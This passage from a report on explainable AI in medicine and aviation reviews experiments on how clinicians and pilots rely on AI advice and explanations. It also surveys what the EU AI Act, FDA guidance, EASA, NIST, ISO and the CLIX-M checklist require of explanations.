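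A rough calculation shows how much an average can hide. Take the midpoints of the ranges in the nursing experiment, a 60% improvement with the best predictions and a 108% decline with the worst. If a tool gave 95 predictions of the best kind and five of the worst, then

average change = 0.95 × 60% − 0.05 × 108% ≈ +52%.

The nurses would have lost all ability to tell whether five patients were in danger, but a hospital that saw only this figure would be very pleased.

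In Jabbour's results without heatmaps, the loss under the biased model was about four times the gain under the standard one. By the same arithmetic, a model that used a biased shortcut for more than about 20% of patients would do more harm than good. With heatmaps, the break-even point would be about 33%. This apparent advantage depends on two small differences that could both be due to chance.

AI Frontiers also warns against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, because no test can cover every situation and a patch can introduce new faults. Morey and colleagues prefer to test whether staff can recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. One of their design principles is that a machine should show people how its representation of a situation is wrong, even when it can't detect the error. A plot of the actual readings can do this, because a nurse may see a steadily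 rising pulse that the algorithm has not taken into account.

The main objection to joint testing is the effort involved. It needs staff time, careful choice of cases and statistical expertise, as Morey and colleagues acknowledge, while testing an algorithm on stored records is quick. Joint tests may also underestimate the danger, since people who see several bad predictions in an hour have more reason to be suspicious than a nurse who sees one in a month. Even so, recruiting staff to review past cases is preferable to discovering a system's failures while treating real patients.

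### Annotations that helped

A trial with doctors looking for bleeding inside the skull had a more encouraging result. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) first reported the trial, and The Lancet Digital Health published it in 2026. The 125 participants were 50 radiologists and 75 other physicians and trainees. Each reviewed the same 50 head scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

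In *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult cases where there was a bleed. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations had an odds ratio of 1.84 for being right. With that help, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time. Much of this gain may come from the advice rather than the annotations. The odds ratio also excludes the 20% of cases where the advice was wrong.

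Gaube and colleagues found that underreliance did more damage than overreliance. Which does more damage depends partly on how often the AI is right. If an AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, a doctor who rejects 15% of its right advice and follows half of its wrong advice makes six mistakes from underreliance and five from overreliance. She is far worse at handling wrong advice, but there is much less of it. If the AI were right on only 30 scans, the same habits would produce 4.5 mistakes from underreliance and ten from overreliance.

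Other professionals also reject a lot of good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including heart traces and knee scans. Participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and rejecting good advice was more common and more damaging than following bad advice.

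Marking the right spot also helped in a 2022 Johns Hopkins University experiment on chest X-rays. In the experiment, 132 radiologists and 88 physicians from internal or emergency medicine each read eight X-rays, with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the image that supported the advice. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

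| | Box on the X-ray | Comparison X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes had a statistically significant advantage when the advice was right and a small, statistically insignificant disadvantage when it was wrong. For a patient with a broken rib, 64% of physicians who saw a box gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw a comparison image. A box shows where to look for a thin crack, whereas a comparison image only shows another patient's fracture.

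When the advice was wrong, physicians were right only about a quarter of the time with either explanation. The boxes also made them accept advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment can't show whether either explanation was better than none, because nobody read the X-rays without AI or with unexplained advice.

Boxes helped radiologists mainly when the AI displayed low confidence, and helped the other physicians mainly when it displayed high confidence. The researchers suggest that the other physicians were swayed by high confidence combined with a precise box, while radiologists were especially sceptical of low confidence combined with a vague comparison. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that in an earlier study by Gaube's team, annotations on correct advice about X-rays also helped non-radiologists significantly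 and radiologists only slightly.

A broader review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), reached a different conclusion about format. Across 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, examples and medical concepts were more often associated with better decisions, while heatmaps and similar methods mostly improved clinicians' opinions of the AI. The boxes in the Johns Hopkins experiment don't contradict this, because radiologists drew them. They were closer to a colleague pointing at a fracture than to a heatmap computed from a model.

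When people perform well with AI advice and heatmaps, the improvement may come from the advice rather than the heatmaps. In one study that the review covers, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI advice and 88.5% with both advice and heatmaps. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a similar pattern among ten sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding comparisons with typical images reduced the error only a little further, and some sonographers did worse with the comparisons than with the predictions alone.

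### Written explanations and medical experience

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, appears to show that medical experience protects people from persuasive explanations. In this skin-disease study, led by Orson Xu, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. They saw either the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or these with a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V, now an old model. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

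Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The increase was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with written explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268).

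Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors. The physicians' low starting accuracy makes this conclusion hard to judge. If a physician working alone would get only 11.5% of such cases right, wrong advice can't lower her accuracy by more than 11.5 points, however often she follows it. Jabbour's clinicians started at 73%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

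A related problem is that the measure of deference can count people who ignored the AI. Xu and colleagues call someone deferential if the AI was also correct on every case the person got right. But a physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would misjudge both of two cases with wrong advice about 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. This also weakens the finding that deferential physicians were already less skilled, because unskilled people are more likely to fit the definition. The study also gave the same task to 320 medical students, and more of them counted as deferential than physicians did, but the measure can't separate greater reliance on the AI from lesser knowledge.

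The results are easier to interpret for the 623 laypeople who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, because their accuracy started at about 70%. The advice they received was right for ten of 12 images.

| Shown to laypeople | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
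| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Each kind of explanation that increased the benefit of right advice also increased the harm of wrong advice. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. They would therefore improve results overall if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, which few patients would accept.

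Written explanations had one clear advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). This could help them decide when to ask a specialist. Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The evidence that explanations can mislead beginners is stronger than the evidence that they can help experts.

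Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that written reasoning can improve specialists' diagnoses. They gave radiologists a language model's diagnoses in several formats. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the highest accuracy and to more appropriate reliance. A list of alternative diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

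Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its mistakes. This fits the idea that explanations work when people can check them. If the model writes that a mass has smooth edges, a radiologist can check that against the image. A list of alternative diagnoses gives her more to consider but no specific claim to check.

### Time pressure and workload

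Almost all these clinicians could take as long as they liked. A nurse on a ward reads an explanation while other patients need her, so its value also depends on workload, which is how much attention and effort her tasks demand. Spending 20 seconds on each of 12 alerts takes only four minutes of a shift, but that time matters a great deal if three of the alerts arrive together while she is helping someone who can't breathe.

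Explanations have not clearly saved clinicians time. In the brain-scan trial, readings with correct, annotated advice were on average 1.8 seconds shorter than readings without AI, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Yesil suggests that readers used the time they might have saved to check the marked areas. If so, hospitals shouldn't be disappointed, because this checking makes the annotations useful.

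The boxes on chest X-rays saved a few seconds compared with the reference images, but physicians also accepted the advice more readily, including when it was wrong. You can't tell from the time alone whether a doctor checked the advice quickly or didn't check it at all. Hospitals that want to know whether an explanation saves time should therefore record speed separately for right and wrong advice.

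In 2024, Emely Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they gave up a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it did seem to make the errors larger, as the experts moved further towards the AI's wrong estimates. With so few participants, the experiment is only weak evidence of what would happen on a busy ward, and it tested advice rather than explanations.

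The maze experiments suggest that time pressure should favour explanations people can check at a glance. A marked spot on a scan is quicker to check than a paragraph of reasoning. No trial with clinicians has yet shown whether the written reasoning that helped radiologists would still help them if they had 30 seconds per case.

### Pilots

Experiments that give professional pilots the same advice with different levels of explanation are rare and small, although pilots have worked with automation for decades and researchers have often studied how they use it.

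In a 2016 test by Garrett Sadler and colleagues at NASA, twelve commercial pilots acted as ground dispatchers who had to find alternative airports for several aircraft under time pressure. A planning tool recommended an airport and runway. At the lowest level of explanation, pilots also saw basic facts such as the weather and runway characteristics. The middle level added the tool's risk rating, and the highest level added the reasons for that rating.

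When the tool explained more, the pilots trusted it more, accepted more of its recommendations and checked them less often. Checking less could be sensible, if the explanation already included what they would have looked up, or it could be complacency. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, because the researchers varied the levels of explanation and risk but not whether the recommendation was right.

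A much older experiment did include wrong advice. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 airline pilots fly a simulator through icing conditions, where ice on the wing and ice on the tail require different, partly opposite responses. Some pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was, and others had a command display, which showed what to do. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be safer in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable.

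Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues have applied a similar idea to AI. They argue that a recommendation makes pilots reason backwards, from the AI's answer to the facts that might support it. They propose continuous support instead, which helps pilots with the facts throughout the flight. It might flag worsening weather at a nearby airport before anyone needs to land there. If the pilots have to divert, they already know the situation and can reason forwards to a choice.

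In 2024, Zhang's team compared the approaches with 32 professional pilots making diversion decisions in a realistic setting. Continuous support helped the pilots reason forwards and consider things that the system didn't cover. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, but they did not always reason forwards when they had both. Their comments suggested that they mainly wanted to gather information quickly.

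On the surgical ward, continuous support could be a plot of the man's breathing, pulse and blood pressure since his operation, with unusual changes highlighted and without the 45% figure. The closest test of this in a hospital setting is the annotations-only condition in Morey and colleagues' experiment, where the AI helped nurses less when it was right and harmed their performance less when it was wrong. A hospital that moves from recommendations to continuous support should therefore expect less benefit from good advice and less harm from bad advice. It would still need to test the highlighting, which can also be wrong.

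### Why the results differ

Accurate advice helped clinicians in every one of these experiments that tested it. Wrong advice made clinicians perform worse in every experiment where they could do well alone and its effect was measured, and no explanation reliably undid the damage. The small extra benefit of explanations in the pooled results is consistent with this. The results differ mostly on whether explanations help people accept good advice.

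Expertise explains some of the variation, but less than one might hope. Jabbour's participants were qualified and treated such patients professionally, yet the biased models misled them. Specialists also gain less from help finding things they would have seen anyway. Experience in a profession differs from experience with a particular tool, and the 223 physicians who kept following worthless labels had seen 60 outcomes.

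Whether people can check the evidence explains more of the pattern. A doctor can look at a marked area of a brain scan and see whether there is blood. To use the heatmap of thin bones, she would have had to recognise what it showed, infer that the model's rating was based on age, and realise that this made the rating unreliable. Even a good annotation can mark only what the AI has found, so if the AI reports that a scan is normal, it has no bleed to mark. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, when the AI wrongly called an X-ray normal, about 80% of physicians got the case wrong with either kind of explanation. Annotations therefore help least when the AI misses a finding, which is often the most dangerous kind of error.

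The prominence of the recommendation is a plausible cause of the sharp drop in the nurses' performance. The icing experiment supports this explanation, as does a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. Pilots in that study received a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments, which they knew how to read, showed a normal engine. The pilots shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared.

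None of these studies isolates the effect of prominence, because the displays also differed in the information they contained. An experiment could easily isolate it by showing all the nurses the same prediction and annotations, with the prediction as a large red bar for half of them and as small grey text below the patient's readings for the rest.

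## What regulators and standards bodies ask of explanations

Companies that sell AI tools to hospitals and airlines face several sets of rules and recommendations about explanations. Some are European laws enforced with fines, while others are advice that a company can ignore. They mostly cover what the company has to provide, and rarely whether the explanations help people make decisions.

### The EU AI Act

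The AI Act binds providers (the companies that develop or sell AI systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them). Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. The nurse's alert tool would probably count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and what risks are foreseeable. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly require an explanation for each alert. When a hospital uses the system, the deployer is the hospital, so a score that puzzles a nurse may still meet the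 requirement if the hospital's technical staff can interpret it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, notice malfunctions, and override or stop it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. But awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. A nurse could pass a quiz on automation bias and still follow a wrong alert an hour later.

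Neither article explicitly requires a test with users. But Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a provider can hardly know whether they can without watching them use it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) addresses how inspectors can check this, and notes that oversight is meant to deal with risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. An inspector could easily check that the screen has an override button and the manual has a page on automation bias, but would need an experiment to find out whether nurses override the right alerts.

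No high-risk system has to meet either article yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

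The delay is partly due to late technical standards. Regulators presume that a provider complies with the law if it follows an official harmonised standard, so the people who write those standards will largely decide whether "effectively" requires providers to test with users or only to add a page to the manual.

The amended law also has a large exception for existing products. If a company sells the first unit of a tool before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy a tool in 2031 that has never had to meet Article 13 or 14. The European Commission must decide by August 2027 where providers of regulated products can skip some of the Act's requirements because other product laws already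 give equal protection.

Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since July 2026 the law has stated that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. A hospital could meet this duty with a training course that leaves its nurses unable to predict when the tool will raise an alert.

### The FDA and independent review

In the United States, an explanation can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a tool. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the developer intends a health professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

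The law is binding, but FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which interprets it, is not. In this guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, the agency recommends that developers do the following:

- state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- identify the inputs and how to obtain them
- describe the method, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language
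- show the relevant facts about each patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

Developers should put the most important information first, because too much information can overwhelm the reader. They may also meet the criterion in another way.

One of the agency's examples is a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure. It shows the doctor which criteria in the treatment guidelines her patient meets and whether any data are missing, so she can compare the list with the guidelines herself. Another example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the criterion. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the doctor can't see which parts of the patient's record it used, which variables influenced the result, or whether the training cases resemble her patients.

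The kidney tool gives the doctor something to check, which is what Fok and Weld think makes explanations useful. Machine-learning tools are harder to review in this way. A description of the training data can help a hospital decide whether a tool suits its patients, but a nurse can't tell from it whether a particular alert is right.

The nurse's tool would be a medical device no matter how good its explanation was. The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The agency's examples of devices include sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect deterioration. A tool that predicts long-term risk of heart attack and stroke from a few ordinary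 facts could go unregulated, but the same tool would be a device if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The examples suggest a broad meaning, since they include software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings.

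The agency's advice on explanations is therefore mainly useful for slower decisions. Urgent alerts fall under its medical device rules, which this guidance does not describe. Those rules may require other kinds of testing.

The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such a test could show that doctors can find and understand the basis for a recommendation, but not necessarily that they reject the recommendation when it is wrong.

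### Aviation

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to aircraft, but the EU must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. In response, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, though the proposal is not binding by itself. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the agency opened a three-month consultation in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

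Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability, technical robustness and human oversight among the elements of the framework. The requirements would depend on how much authority an AI system has and how much it affects safety.

EASA made explainability a central part of its 2024 guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them. There, explainability means giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. Electronics Era's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Safety Critical Systems* describes how EASA separates operational explainability, for end users such as pilots, from development explainability, for engineers. For example, a pilot who has to divert may need to learn within seconds that a runway is too short when wet, while an engineer investigating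 the same recommendation can spend a week on the training data.

In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Its November 2025 slides show that it was moving overreliance from its ethics objectives to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. This makes sense because human-factors specialists often test equipment with crews. But the rules aren't final, so it isn't settled whether developers will have to test explanations with pilots.

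### NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. NIST is not a regulator, and nobody has to follow them. Applied to the nurse's tool, they would be:

1. **Explanation:** the tool gives evidence or reasons for its score.
2. **Meaningful:** the nurse can understand them.
3. **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the tool produced the score.
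4. **Knowledge limits:** the tool operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A tool can satisfy NIST's first principle with an explanation that is wrong or incomprehensible, so the second and third principles are also necessary. The third is faithfulness. The fourth is the most useful for uncertainty awareness, because a tool that followed it would not give a two-year-old a score based on data from adults. NIST doesn't set a required test or a minimum score for any of the four principles.

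ISO/IEC TS 6254, which two international standards bodies published in 2025, is also voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it compulsory. These bodies often use technical specifications like this one when a subject is still developing. It describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods might suit them at each stage of an AI system's life. A developer could use it to choose between showing a contribution chart and showing similar past cases, but it doesn't certify that the chosen explanation helps anyone.

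### The CLIX-M checklist

The most detailed proposal for medicine is a voluntary checklist by researchers, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025). It gives developers, researchers and journal reviewers 14 items to report about explanations in clinical AI. Two of the team, Jessica Rahman and Alana Delaforce, also interviewed intensive-care staff about explanations for alerts.

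| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| Purpose | 1. Purpose of the explanations |
| Clinical attributes | 2. Domain relevance; 3. Coherence; 4. Actionability |
| Decision attributes | 5. Correctness; 6. Confidence; 7. Consistency; 8. Robustness; 9. Causal validity |
| Model attributes | 10. Narrative reasoning; 11. Bias and fairness; 12. Troubleshooting; 13. Interpretation; 14. Limitations |

The paper classifies item 10, on how explanations relate to a patient's progress over time, as a model attribute in its table but as a decision attribute in its text.

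This example uses an invented patient to show how the items work. She has been in hospital for 20 days and has a risk score of 40%. The chart starts from an average of 5%, then adds 14 points for fast breathing, 12 for her long stay and 9 for a fast pulse. Its purpose is to help a nurse decide whether to call the response team. The purpose affects which other checklist items matter, because the clinical ones may be unimportant if the chart is only meant to help engineers find faults.

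**Relevance, coherence and actionability.** Clinicians rate each of these on a four-point scale. Relevance runs from "very irrelevant" through "irrelevant" and "relevant" to "very relevant", and coherence has the same kind of steps. Actionability runs from "not actionable" through "slightly actionable" and "actionable" to "highly actionable". No scale has a neutral middle, so raters have to take a side. Here are some plausible ratings:

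| Factor | Relevance | Coherence | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | Very relevant | Very coherent | Highly actionable |
| 20 days in hospital | Relevant | Coherent | Not actionable |
| Fast pulse | Very relevant | Coherent | Actionable |

Brankovic and colleagues recommend asking several experts and advise against treating the sum of the three ratings as meaningful. A total would hide that a long stay is a reasonable sign of risk but one a nurse can do nothing about.

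They use length of stay as an example, and suggest that screens for clinicians should display only highly relevant, actionable factors and, at most, offer others as optional context. This could make an explanation less faithful. If the hospital hides the long stay, the visible figures add up to 28% and the nurse can't see where the other 12 points came from. She may assume that the patient's breathing explains the whole alert.

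**Correctness** is the share of explanations that match the truth, where researchers know it. Suppose doctors review 50 past alerts and identify the main cause of each patient's decline. If the chart's top factor matches that cause in 35 cases, correctness is 70%.

For images, researchers can measure how well the highlighted area matches the area an expert marked:

overlap = area in both / area in either.

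If the AI highlights 6 cm², the radiologist marks 4 cm² and 3 cm² is in both areas, the overlap is 3/7 of the total area covered, or 0.43. A simpler measure, the hit rate, is how often the explanation points to a place inside the area the expert marked.

These measures compare explanations with medical facts, not with the model. If the model gave a high score mainly because of a long stay, but the patient had pneumonia, a chart that put the long stay first would be faithful to the model but still count as incorrect. A hospital should therefore test faithfulness separately.

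**Confidence** shows how stable an explanation is. To test this, researchers can repeatedly draw a random part of the data, perhaps 70%, and recalculate which factors matter most overall, or retrain the model several times with different random starting points. If fast breathing always ranks first or second but length of stay ranks anywhere from second to sixth, the importance of fast breathing is more certain.

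This does little to help the nurse decide whether to believe the alert. An explanation can be stable even when the score is wrong, and the rankings describe the model's behaviour across many patients, not the certainty of this patient's score.

To assess **consistency**, researchers check how much explanations change with the settings, whether methods select the same factors across a group of patients, and whether the methods agree on which factors raise or lower one patient's risk. The last two checks use the kinds of scores that Krishna and colleagues developed.

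Some disagreements matter less than one would expect from the scores. Suppose one method's top three factors are breathing rate, length of stay and pulse, and another's are oxygen flow, length of stay and pulse. Their agreement is 2/3, but breathing rate and oxygen flow both relate to the lungs, so a nurse might respond to either list in the same way. Brankovic and colleagues warn about this pair of measurements.

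Combining several methods, for instance by majority vote, can make explanations more robust, although it may take too long for urgent decisions.

**Bias and troubleshooting** may be the most useful items for the hospital. Brankovic and colleagues note that a model may be biased if length of stay, age, race or gender has unusually high importance, so the 12 points for a long stay are worth investigating. They also recommend comparing the main factors in correct and incorrect outputs. If a fast pulse added an average of 16 points to false alerts and 9 to correct ones, the hospital could warn nurses to be more careful with alerts based mainly on the pulse. But the pulse contributions in the two groups would probably overlap, so 16 points would not prove an alert false.

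None of the checklist's 14 items requires researchers to measure whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanation. The "decision attributes" describe the explanation and the model, not what the clinician does. Brankovic and colleagues acknowledge that the clinical ratings mostly measure plausibility. A plausible explanation for a wrong alert can make a nurse more likely to follow it. Researchers who use the checklist should at least collect separate ratings of the explanations for correct and incorrect alerts. If clinicians find both sets equally coherent, the explanations are not helping them spot errors.

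Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional. They plan to seek wider agreement through a Delphi process, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. They expect trials at several institutions later. In *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (August 2026), Barki, Chouchen and colleagues wrote that the checklist still needed validation in clinical settings. They found no validated instrument that measured both the technical fidelity of an explanation and its clinical relevance. They also cite a review of 69 studies of explainable AI for cancer, which found that 87% did not rigorously assess their explanations.

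### Where the requirements stop

The table shows the closest match in each document to the five standards. A dash means that the document sets no requirement or measure.

| Document | Understanding | Satisfaction | Uncertainty awareness | Appropriate reliance | Decision quality | Test with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Staff can understand the system's abilities and limits | – | Instructions state accuracy and known risks | Staff can override the system and know about automation bias | – | Not explicitly required |
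| FDA guidance | Professionals can review the basis of advice | – | Output shows missing data | Professionals don't rely primarily on the advice | – | "In some cases" |
| EASA proposal | Explainability for end users | Not final | Not final | Overreliance, under human factors | Not final | Not final |
| NIST principles | Users can understand the explanation | – | The system stays within its limits | – | – | Not required |
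| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Methods for different audiences | – | – | – | – | Not required |
| CLIX-M | – | Ratings of relevance, coherence and actionability | Confidence in the explanation, not the advice | – | – | Ratings only |

Article 14 comes closest to a standard for decision quality because it requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, but it provides no way to measure whether oversight achieves this. The entries for reliance have a similar weakness, because a nurse who is free to override an alert may still follow it when it is wrong, and one who reads the basis for a recommendation may only become more convinced by it.

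A company could therefore do nearly everything in the table and still make its users' decisions worse. It could write clear instructions, list the inputs, warn about automation bias and get high ratings from clinicians for an explanation that leads nurses to make more mistakes. This risk is realistic because no explanation in the trials reliably protected professionals from wrong advice.

### Why regulators leave the method open

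Regulators have good reasons for not prescribing a particular kind of explanation. The AI Act covers many kinds of systems, and its oversight rule requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A contribution chart that helps a cardiologist plan treatment could be useless in an emergency. The FDA wants the level of detail to suit the user and the setting, and allows any approach that makes independent review possible. EASA argues that aviation rules have to change with the technology and operational experience.

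Regulators also want to limit costs. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that the FDA's commissioner presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency issued it without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size. When the European Union relaxed the duty on AI literacy, it cited the burden on smaller companies in particular.

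The research supports leaving the format of explanations open. Pooled experiments have not shown that one kind of explanation is clearly better than the others, and a law that required SHAP charts would have forced hospitals to keep using a method with known problems.

A regulator can let companies choose how to explain a system's output and still require evidence that the explanation works. For software that alerts nurses, the regulator could allow a chart, similar cases or no explanation at all, provided the company reported how often nurses followed correct and incorrect alerts with and without the explanation. Such a rule would give companies a reason to drop explanations that don't help.

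Small companies would find these tests hardest to afford, and a company might have to repeat them at other hospitals or whenever it updated its model. A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring tests only where wrong advice could cause serious injury and accepting earlier results after minor updates. A deterioration alert would still be expensive to test.

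## How to compare explanation aids

Published studies can help a hospital shortlist explanation aids, but they rarely show which one would suit its staff. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) noted that earlier studies had tried different explanations on different tasks, with incomplete and mixed results, so they compared four common aids using the same tests.

### Four aids and three properties

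Wang and Yin judged each aid by whether it improved people's understanding of the AI, helped them recognise when the AI was uncertain, and supported calibrated trust, which is close to appropriate reliance.

In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce and fir were the main trees in an area of forest. Both experiments had five groups. One group saw only the AI's predictions, and the other four each saw one aid as well. These invented examples show what the aids might look like for one defendant:

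| Aid | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Across all defendants, past offences matter most and age comes second |
| Feature contribution | This man's six past offences raised his risk, and his age lowered it |
| Nearest examples | Four of the five most similar past defendants reoffended |
| Counterfactual | With two past offences instead of six, the AI would have predicted that he would not reoffend |

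For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and then made a final one. The AI's confidence was high in some cases and low in others, so the researchers could check whether people responded to the difference. The researchers measured calibrated trust by distinguishing appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust. At the end, participants answered factual questions about the AI and rated how well they understood it.

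*Are Explanations Helpful?* found that feature contributions met more of the three properties than the other aids did on the reoffending task. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust, even though researchers often say they resemble how people explain decisions to each other. On the forest task, many aids met none of the properties.

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports that two of the four aids improved appropriate trust only slightly on the reoffending task, and none improved it on the forest task.

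Wang and Yin extended the work in a 2022 journal article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which covers three experiments and two types of AI model, one simpler and one more complex. With the more complex model, feature contributions still met more of the properties on the familiar task.

### Why familiarity matters

Wang and Yin chose one task about reoffending and one about forest cover because people tend to think they know more about reoffending. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they did.

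The results probably differ because people need some knowledge of a subject to use an explanation. Most people have a view on whether six past offences should raise someone's risk, so they can compare the chart with what they expect. If a chart shows that a hillside's elevation made spruce more likely, most people have nothing to compare it with.

But the pilot measured how much people thought they knew, and they may have been wrong. The tasks also differed in their data and their AI models, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner test would give the same alerts and explanations to people who know different amounts about the subject, such as senior nurses and first-year students.

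Other comparisons have favoured different aids. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared six aids and a no-explanation group in a study of 286 people, and the results favoured counterfactuals. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which may have helped them learn how to use the explanations. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai ran another study on reoffending, with 559 people, and found that feature attributions and counterfactuals served different goals. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published ranking and has to run its own comparison.

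### Fix the decision and the cost of each error

The hospital should first write down exactly what the nurse has to decide. For example, she reads a past patient's record up to the moment the tool gave its advice, then chooses whether to call the response team or repeat the readings in half an hour. The rest of the record shows whether the patient deteriorated within 24 hours. Some patients will have stayed well only because someone treated them, so senior clinicians who haven't seen the AI's advice should review the doubtful cases.

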